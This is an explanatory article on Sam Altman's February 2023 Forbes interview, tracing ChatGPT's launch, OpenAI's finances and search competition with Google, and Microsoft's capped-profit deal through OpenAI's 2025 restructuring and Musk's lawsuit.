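# Sam Altman's February 2023 Forbes interview on ChatGPT, Microsoft and AGI

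## The interview and OpenAI's position in early 2023

On 3 February 2023 the American business magazine Forbes published an interview by Alex Konrad and Kenrick Cai with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, about two months earlier. Microsoft had confirmed a new investment of up to $10 billion in the company less than two weeks before the interview appeared. Altman talked about web search, OpenAI's unusual corporate structure and whether a far more capable AI would "break capitalism".

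This account relies on the passages that Fortune and Futurism quoted from the interview, not the full text, so Altman may have qualified some of these remarks in passages they did not quote. Most of the quotations come from two Fortune articles published on the same day: Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’*, and Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman loves that ChatGPT means he doesn’t have to...*. Mollman focused on everyday uses. When Forbes asked for the coolest thing anyone had done with the technology, Altman declined to choose. He said he got the most use out of summaries of long articles and email threads, and that he also used ChatGPT to debug code.

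### OpenAI, language models and AGI

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Jeremy Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article published nine days before the interview, traces the idea to a dinner in July 2015. The guests worried that one company would control the most powerful AI, because Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory they thought most likely to build it. The founders promised to publish their research and give away their code. Donors pledged $1 billion, but tax records show that the nonprofit received only a fraction of it.

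The money ran short because training large AI systems came to cost tens of millions of dollars in computing alone. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Altman became chief executive that May. He had run Y Combinator, a well-known startup programme, and was known for raising money rather than for research. By January 2023 OpenAI had around 300 staff and a reported valuation of $29 billion.

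ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network (a program very loosely modelled on the connections in a brain) that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Predicting text lets it write, summarise and answer questions. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has about 175 billion adjustable connections. Its training text included a large part of the web, Wikipedia and two big collections of books.

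OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ChatGPT was far from that in early 2023. Kahn judged its writing good enough for a high school class but rarely as polished as an expert's. Altman had written on Twitter in July 2022 that AGI was probably necessary for humanity's survival, but Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kahn that "AGI is just silly".

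### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

ChatGPT began as an attempt to make GPT-3 easier to steer. The model could write fluently, but users often struggled to get what they wanted from it. One team at OpenAI proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives rewards when it does well, and adjusts to get more rewards. A chatbot suited this method because its users would supply steady feedback. The team started building one in early 2022.

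The first testers did not take to ChatGPT and could not tell what they were supposed to talk to it about, according to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president. OpenAI then tried building specialised chatbots for professionals, but that effort also stalled, partly because the company lacked suitable training data. It returned to the general chatbot, by Brockman's account almost as a last resort, and on 30 November 2022 Altman announced on Twitter that anyone could try it for free. Brockman told Kahn that he had thought at the time, "I don't know if this is going to work".

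Altman told investors at an event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023 that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything", meaning about a tenth of the attention that ChatGPT received. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, while Facebook took ten months to reach a million users. In the week of the Forbes interview, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. They wrote that they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster in 20 years of following the industry.

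The story that ChatGPT was an accidental hit calls for some caution, because it comes from executives looking back on a success. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT while raising a large funding round, when a popular product was very valuable to it. The company told Fortune that the timing was a coincidence. Even if OpenAI did time the launch to please investors, its financial forecasts from this period suggest that the result astonished it.

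### Revenue forecasts and what followed

OpenAI documents obtained by Fortune put the company's 2022 revenue at just under $30 million. None of this can have come from ChatGPT, which was free and only a month old at the end of the year. OpenAI projected expenses of $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for other operating costs. Kahn reports a projected net loss of $544.5 million, excluding employee stock options, but that figure is the sum of the three expenses. Subtracting revenue would give a loss of about $515 million. Woo and Efrati later reported a similar total in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*, citing three people who knew the company's finances.

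ChatGPT's popularity at first made OpenAI's finances worse. Altman told Musk on Twitter that each chat cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. One chat each for the 100 million monthly users would have cost $1 million to $9 million a month, and many people had far more than one. OpenAI announced a trial of a monthly subscription in the week of the interview.

As ChatGPT drew in customers, OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024. Both figures turned out far too low. By the end of August 2023, Fortune (2023) put revenue at about $80 million a month. At that rate, the last five months of the year alone would have brought in $400 million, twice the forecast for the whole year. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 leaked in June 2026, and Ed Zitron (2026) published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting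 $34 Billion* after the Financial Times had verified them. Revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, more than three times what OpenAI had told investors to expect, and $13.07 billion in 2025.

Many of the larger numbers in circulation are annualised revenue, which scales up the sales of a short period, often a month, to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is well above what it has actually taken in. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, used this measure in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) to report the company's revenue for 2023 to 2025.

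| Year | Revenue forecast that Kahn reported | Revenue in the accounts that Zitron published | Annualised revenue that Friar gave | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | just under $30 million | – | – | $544.5 million (projected) |
| 2023 | $200 million | – | $2 billion | – |
| 2024 | over $1 billion | $3.7 billion | $6 billion | $12.48 billion |
| 2025 | – | $13.07 billion | over $20 billion | $34 billion |

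Costs grew almost as dramatically, but in the documents from early 2023 OpenAI had not projected its expenses beyond 2022 or said when it might turn a profit. It spent over $18 for every dollar of revenue in 2022, about $3.40 in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. (*OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses against $13 billion in revenue* (Edwards, 2026) gives the spending per dollar as $2.37 in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025, but those are the losses per dollar.) The gap between spending and revenue still widened, from roughly half a billion dollars in 2022 to an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was larger, mainly because of an accounting charge on convertible interests and warrants, so the operating loss is the better measure of how the business was doing.

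Friar links OpenAI's revenue growth to its computing capacity. Between 2023 and 2025, capacity grew 9.5-fold and annualised revenue grew tenfold, and she argues that more capacity would have brought in customers sooner. She may well be right, but capacity and revenue would also rise together if demand came first and OpenAI bought capacity to meet it.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its first quarter at that level, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report that cites a person familiar with the matter. At that rate, OpenAI takes in its entire projected revenue for 2022 in under seven hours. The latest annualised figure is about $50 billion, for the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026),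 which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. OpenAI had greatly underestimated its revenue in early 2023, but the Journal reported that the November figure was about 20% below the company's internal forecast and had been roughly unchanged for two months.

A quarter with $10 billion of sales would ordinarily give an annualised figure of $40 billion. The higher number is possible if sales rose steeply towards the end of September, but OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that another figure, $70 billion from September 2026, came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with that of its rival Anthropic. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut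 as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The figure under OpenAI's own method was $50 billion.

### How the press received the interview

None of this growth was visible in February 2023, when the obvious question about OpenAI was whether it could take so much of Microsoft's money and remain the kind of organisation it had set out to be. Fortune covered the interview with that question in mind. Bove compared Altman's remarks with OpenAI's 2015 launch statement, in which the founders promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and noted that sceptics now saw a company behaving much more like an ordinary business. Kahn's reporting partly supported the sceptics. Former employees told him that a broad research programme had narrowed mostly to language, and some said the pressure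 to work on language models rose after Microsoft first invested in 2019, partly because those models could be sold soon. Brockman answered that the partnership protected the research culture, since Microsoft already had the thousands of salespeople OpenAI would otherwise have needed to hire.

Noor Al-Sibai's *OpenAI CEO Says His Tech Is Poised to “Break Capitalism”*, published by the technology news site Futurism, suggested that Altman might be trying to head off bad press. It concluded that confusion was the most rational response to a company founded to prevent the worst outcomes of AGI and now racing to build it. That contrast is fair, but the article overstates Altman's claim. It reports him as saying that his company will ultimately bring about capitalism's downfall, while the words it quotes are conditional on AGI "really truly fully" happening and describe only what he can imagine.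 Fortune's headline made a different mistake by linking the remark to ChatGPT, which Altman had not done.

Al-Sibai also explains AGI as another name for sentient AI and reports that Altman did not think AI was close to gaining consciousness, though she does not quote him on the subject. OpenAI's definition of AGI does not mention consciousness. It requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a system could do without having any experiences. Mistaking AGI for sentient AI changes the meaning of the remark about capitalism, because an economy in which machines do most paid work better than people would face an upheaval whether or not the machines felt anything.

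Some of Altman's remarks to Forbes, such as his fondness for summaries, were matters of taste, but others can be checked against later events. He did not think ChatGPT replaced web search, though he thought an AI system someday could. He said that OpenAI's structure was, as far as he knew, unlike any other company's, and that he was doing all he could to keep OpenAI from hoarding the benefits of AI. He expected that OpenAI would again need a different structure if AGI broke capitalism.

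## Whether ChatGPT would replace web search

Altman told Forbes that people who focused on web search were missing the bigger opportunity. Mollman quotes him as more interested in "what comes way beyond search". His view that ChatGPT did not replace search was about a product anyone could try in February 2023. He added that "someday, an A.I. system could", but he gave no date and claimed only that it was possible, so no outcome could prove him wrong. Usage figures do show how far people had moved from search engines to chatbots by late 2026.

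### What ChatGPT lacked in early 2023

In February 2023, ChatGPT was a poor substitute for a search engine. It had no access to the web, and its training text contained almost nothing from after 2021, so it could not tell a user last night's football score or whether a shop was still open.

ChatGPT also could not cite its sources. Training adjusts a language model's connections slightly in response to each passage, and the effects of an enormous number of passages mix together, so the model has no stored text to consult and no record of which page a particular fact came from. Users who asked ChatGPT for references often got plausible titles of works that did not exist.

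A search engine has roughly the opposite strengths. It indexes current web pages and sends people to them, but users have to read and judge the pages themselves. Many people evidently preferred a direct answer, even a slow and unreliable one. *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's popularity despite those faults surprised Fox.

### How a chatbot searches the web

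Both limits mostly or entirely go away if the chatbot fetches web pages before it answers. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, use the term "AI search" for systems in which a language model writes an answer using information retrieved from the web.

When a user asks something, the system first decides whether the question needs a search. A request to define a word usually does not, while a question about a share price does. If a search is needed, the system writes one or more queries and sends them to a search engine, which returns a list of pages. Software then copies passages from those pages into the model's input, next to the user's question. The model still writes its answer by predicting text, but with the passages in its input, it tends to draw on them. The answer includes links to the pages.

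None of this requires retraining the model, so an answer can draw on an article published an hour ago. The software can link to its sources because it records which page each passage came from. The search may still find a bad page, or the model may misread a good one, but the user can now open the source and check.

A chatbot of this kind still needs a search engine behind it. It chooses among the links and reads the pages, which people used to do themselves.

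### The new Bing and Altman's change of tone

Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, within a week of the Forbes interview. Altman promoted the new product in an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, where he no longer treated search as outdated. He saw "fabulous" opportunities to make money from it and said he would not feel great if he were "sitting on a lethargic search monopoly", as Taylor (2023) reported in *ChatGPT creator aims jab at ‘lethargic’ Google*.

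The two interviews do not strictly contradict each other. Altman had told Forbes that ChatGPT did not replace search, and Bing combined a language model with a search engine. His jab at Google was also mainly about advertising revenue. But he was helping to launch a partner's product at the time, so the Stratechery interview is weak evidence of what he expected to happen to Google.

Google was still worried. It had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and it hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard. Bard made a mistake in its first public demonstration, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value.

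OpenAI later competed directly with Google by launching ChatGPT Search, which it opened to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with an account on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman at a 2025 hearing whether ChatGPT would replace Google as the primary search engine, he still answered "Probably not" and called Google a "ferocious competitor", although he had said that he no longer used Google himself, as Okemwa reported in *Sam Altman says "I don't do Google searches anymore"*.

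### Google, Bing and ChatGPT in 2026

Judged by market share, almost nothing happened to Google. *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages monthly data from StatCounter, a web analytics company:

| Share of search engine use | 2022 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, worldwide | 92.08% | 90.42% |
| Bing, worldwide | 3.20% | 4.85% |
| Google, United States | 87.21% | 85.39% |
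| Bing, United States | 6.91% | 9.53% |

Bing's worldwide search share grew by about half to its highest level on record, but it remained below 5%, and Google still dominated the market.

However, these figures are very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT is replacing web search, because StatCounter counts the visitors that search engines send to websites and leaves out chatbots. If every search engine lost half its users to ChatGPT, Google's share in the table would stay the same.

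Revenue is a better test, since a loss of searches should eventually reduce advertising sales. Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is more than six times OpenAI's total revenue for the same quarter, which The Straits Times reported as $10 billion.

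Growth had slowed, though, from 17% in the previous quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, partly because overall revenue and profit also missed forecasts. One fund manager said that investors worried about AI "cannibalizing the franchise" needed to see search grow faster (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

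ChatGPT grew much faster over the same years. It had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, 900 million in February 2026 and 1.2 billion by that autumn. Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, reached 1 billion monthly users in October 2026. Monthly counts include people who don't use the service every week, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than it looks.

Most of what people type into a chatbot is not a search, so user numbers exaggerate the threat to Google. Search volume is a more relevant measure, and OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Fry counts only questions for which ChatGPT searches the web. If the figure is right, ChatGPT handles perhaps three or four times as many searches as Bing.

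Shi and colleagues point out that the report of OpenAI's claim gives no source for the Google figure. The comparison may also understate how many questions have moved from Google to ChatGPT, because people used to ask Google for definitions and simple explanations that ChatGPT now gives without searching the web.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026, which obliges OpenAI to assess the risks of its search function and submit to independent audits. ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the European Union, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

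### How people divide their questions

These totals don't show whether people stop using Google once they start using ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues studied this with browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. The share of active households that visited ChatGPT in a given month rose from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%, while Google's share stayed near 49%.

The researchers first compared 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that took it up later. At first, the new users made about nine more searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo combined. After 20 to 30 weeks, they were making about 14 fewer a week, a fall of 39% from their earlier average. But ChatGPT may not have caused the decline, because households choose when to start using it. Someone starting a job hunt, for example, may turn to ChatGPT and Google at the same time,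 then use both less when the hunt is over.

OpenAI's decision to open ChatGPT Search to people without an account allowed a cleaner test, because users did not choose the date. The study compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose after the change, but the estimated effect on ordinary searches was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week.

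Light searchers, households that had made fewer than about 18 searches a week, cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%, while heavier searchers showed no detectable fall. The result for light searchers is statistically significant but hard to explain by their extra ChatGPT use. They added only about one session every nine weeks, so each extra session would have had to replace more than 30 searches. ChatGPT may have become much more useful in the sessions they were already having, or part of the fall may have had another cause.

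*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites an estimate that people who adopted language models made roughly 20% fewer searches. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which adopters asked a chatbot their questions but kept using Google for navigational searches, such as typing a company's name to reach its website. Search advertisements held steady because they appeared alongside those navigational searches.

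Google executive Sissie Hsiao testified in an antitrust trial that searches about maths and homework had fallen since ChatGPT's debut, but that such searches bring in little advertising money, Fortune reported. This helps to explain how Google could lose searches and still earn more. According to Hsiao, however, the head of Google's advertising business believed that AI would eventually reduce search revenue.

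The desktop study leaves out phones and ends in July 2025, when ChatGPT had far fewer users than it has now. More people may have switched since then.

### Google's own AI answers

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. It also offers AI Mode, which lets people have a conversation with the search engine. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones.

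Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI for the fastest growth in search queries in five years. More queries do not necessarily bring in more money, or even mean that people want to know more things, since people often ask follow-up questions in a conversation. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue.

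The summaries reduce clicks on search results. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025 produced an AI summary. Just over a quarter of those ended without the user following any link, compared with 16% of searches that showed only traditional results (Fortune, 2025). This comparison cannot settle whether the summaries cause the difference, because people may get them for questions that are easier to answer. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect in a field experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, and found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

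ChatGPT sends people to other websites less often than Google does. In the browsing records that Shi and colleagues analysed, users went on to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Because a session can contain several questions, the gap per question is probably wider. However, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, which examined Google and the discussion site Reddit, found that AI search increased engagement on Reddit.

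By late 2026, AI had changed what a search engine does much more than which search engine people use. If "replace" means that people stop going to Google, Altman was right about ChatGPT in 2023, and the "someday" he spoke of had not come. But AI was already replacing the web search people knew in 2023 in the sense that it read the pages and wrote the answer, and much of that change was happening inside Google.

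### Summaries, code and life beyond search

The uses that Altman valued most in early 2023 were summarising and programming. He said that asking ChatGPT about programming felt as if he had "a super brilliant programmer that I can talk to". Both uses suited ChatGPT's strengths at the time, because the user supplies the article or the faulty code and the model does not need information about recent events. A programmer can also run the code to see whether it works. A bad summary is harder to catch, especially for a reader who has not read the original.

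The browsing records give a rough idea of how people used ChatGPT for technical work two years later. When people used ChatGPT while browsing software developer sites, they went on from ChatGPT to another website in 13.6% of sessions. This was the highest rate for any kind of browsing, but about six in seven of these sessions still led to no recorded visit. That fits Altman's picture of asking a knowledgeable colleague instead of looking something up, though the records do not show whether the answers were good.

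Altman's larger bet was that search would be a small part of what people wanted from AI. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard tested something close to this when they analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Most use was for something other than looking up facts, with practical guidance and writing together making up roughly half. But the share of conversations in which people sought information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, as Tech Digest reported.

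## Microsoft's investment and the limits on profit

According to Bove, Altman believed that no single company should own AI and that OpenAI, with a structure "unlike any other corporate structure out there", could balance its mission against its need for money. The structure's two main safeguards were a nonprofit's control of the company and a limit on investors' returns. By December 2026 the limits on profit were gone, though the nonprofit still had formal control.

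### The 2019 design

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) introduced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a limit agreed in advance, and any returns above it belonged to the original charity, OpenAI Nonprofit.

First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later limits with each investor individually and expected the multiple to fall as the company made progress.

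A cap this high matters only if the company is extraordinarily successful. An investor whose money grew twentyfold would have kept all of it. But OpenAI thought that AGI might create vastly more value than it would owe its investors and employees, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial interest in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

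Altman was probably right that the design was unusual. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that he had found it "surprising and interesting" and had never seen anything like it, the technology news site GeekWire reported. Charities had controlled companies before, so the profit cap was the main new feature.

### What the 2023 deal promised Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, then committed up to $10 billion in January 2023. Documents that Kahn described show how OpenAI would have divided its profits. Once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. Its share would then fall to 49%, up to a limit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also receive 49%, up to about $150 billion. When Microsoft and the others reached their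 limits, their shares of the profits would pass to the nonprofit.

Kahn's wording leaves it unclear whether the $92 billion includes the $13 billion that Microsoft would already have recovered. If it does, the sums are as follows:

| Stage | Microsoft's share of profits | Amount Microsoft receives | Profit OpenAI must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the investment | 75% | $13 billion | $17.3 billion |
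| Reaching the limit | 49% | $79 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Total | – | $92 billion | about $179 billion |

If the $92 billion came on top of the $13 billion, OpenAI would have to make about $205 billion.

Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, supports the lower figure. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, gave $92 billion as the "target redemption amount". *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) explains this as the overall return on the $13 billion. Microsoft's limit was therefore about seven times its investment. Even the lower figure was very large for a company with less than $30 million in annual revenue, and it was about twice the $85 billion in pretax profit that Microsoft had made over the previous 12 months.

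The limit was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to a footnote in the memo reported by GeekWire. Ignoring inflation adjustments and any payments along the way, $92 billion would become $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four, more than double the original amount.

A cap that grows this fast may never limit what Microsoft receives. The first increase would have added $18.4 billion to the amount Microsoft could receive, and OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. The longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more it would have to earn before the nonprofit received most of the money.

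Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the terms by testifying that the return could just as easily have been zero and that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. Another Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, put the company's total spending related to OpenAI at more than $100 billion by June 2026. That figure includes the cost of cloud services that OpenAI pays Microsoft for, so it overstates how much Microsoft stood to lose.

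Nadella had also written in an April 2022 email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* treats the email as proof that Microsoft did not invest for the mission. That is probably true, but the 2019 design was meant to keep the mission first even though investors would want money.

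### The board's failed removal of Altman

Altman told TIME that the nonprofit had "full control and governance" over the capped-profit company. On 17 November 2023 the board tried to use that control by dismissing him. At other directors' request, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The directors voted 4–0 to remove him, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

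Microsoft had no warning. By the next day, Nadella had lawyers preparing the paperwork for a new company, and Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

The board relented after five days. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Helen Toner, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible and "changed the calculus" about how to serve the mission. Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. Meyer (2023) titled a Fortune article about the result *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

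Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Nadella said that OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice.

The nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of the board's concerns, because the crisis put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

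### The restructuring of October 2025

Altman's removal and return prompted OpenAI to try to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that part under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

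On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation then held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. They all held ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

Although Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the foundation did, only the foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors. It holds a special class of shares for this purpose, under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission or sell itself. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can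 stop a model's release.

These are substantial powers, but the people who hold them also help run the business. All but one of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, and OpenAI agreed that within a year just one more would serve only on the foundation's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's dismissal of Altman, though its failure to keep him out arguably strengthens his point.

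The effect on the nonprofit's finances depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to generate $275 billion to pay every holder in full. The nonprofit would get only $6.08 billion of that, about 2%, but it would get everything beyond the $275 billion. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a similar estimate of $272 billion for the old caps.

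Schizer's figures allow a rough comparison with the new terms:

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 limits | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement at a total of about $363 billion. Below that total, it does better with shares, and above it, the old limits would have given it more. The yearly increases in those limits would have raised the break-even point, to about $727 billion if every limit had doubled. New investors have also come in since 2023, and the foundation can receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

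Even so, the foundation gave up most of the money in the case the cap was meant for, in which an AI company became so profitable that its investors could not reasonably expect to keep all the profit. In return, it gained a large stake that did not depend on everyone else being paid first. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that this gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He later testified that the new structure also attracted a wider range of investors. The old limits would have been worth little to the nonprofit if OpenAI had run out of money, but nobody can know how much OpenAI could have raised while keeping them.

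### Microsoft's other income from OpenAI

The profit cap never covered everything Microsoft could earn from OpenAI. Microsoft also sold OpenAI computing power through its cloud service, Azure, and received a fixed percentage of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had to make both payments even while it was losing money.

In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to OpenAI (2025). In exchange for this and other concessions, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The agreement let Microsoft keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, but it held them for only another six months.

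In April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, whether or not it reaches AGI. OpenAI (2026) said that the total it would pay was now capped, and The Information reported the cap as $38 billion. The Information's *OpenAI to Save $97B in Microsoft Deal, Satya Nadella Testifies* (2026) puts OpenAI's saving at $97 billion. The new cap leaves more money in the company for all its shareholders, including Microsoft, but unlike the old profit cap, it sends nothing directly to the nonprofit.

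Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI kept growing after exclusivity ended. *Microsoft (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) reports $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, based on the company's annual filing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue for that quarter.

Microsoft's $10 billion roughly equalled what OpenAI earned from all its customers in the same quarter. OpenAI needed outside money to keep spending at that rate. The $10 billion is not Microsoft's profit, because running the data centres is expensive. Microsoft does not disclose its margin.

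So far no single company owns AI, as Altman hoped, but OpenAI's structure has had little to do with that. Marc Warner, who ran the London AI company Faculty, had told Kahn that general-purpose algorithms were usually too hard to defend for one company to capture all the returns. By late 2026 OpenAI faced strong competition from Google and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* covers a podcast interview in which Altman said he was still worried that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI.

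### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit laboratory into a business. He sought $79 billion to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), and said he would give the money to charity. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI.

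His lawyers argued that Microsoft had known what was happening from the start. In a March 2018 email, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for-profit thing on its back". Scott testified that he had been thinking of Reid Hoffman, a donor who sat on Microsoft's board, and that he later learned Hoffman was investing in the for-profit company. This makes the email less damaging, though Hoffman's approval doesn't show what other donors had agreed to.

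The evidence about control was stronger. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in the for-profit company and could block major transactions, but said it had never refused a request. Nadella was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made or research it had produced. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff argued that a rich foundation was no substitute for the charity Musk had funded, whose purpose was to develop safe AGI itself.

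Nadella told the court that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when nobody else would, and that the partnership had created one of the world's largest nonprofits. The foundation's stake was worth almost $200 billion by the time of the trial. A stake of that size rebuts the complaint that the charity was left with nothing, but it doesn't address Toberoff's point about the charity's purpose.

The defence also attacked Musk's motives. Sutskever testified that Musk had not objected to a for-profit structure when the founders discussed one in 2017, but had insisted on control and most of the economic interest. Nadella said that Musk had never contacted him to object to Microsoft's deals with OpenAI. But Musk had texted Altman "This is a bait and switch" in late 2022, after learning of the planned $10 billion investment.

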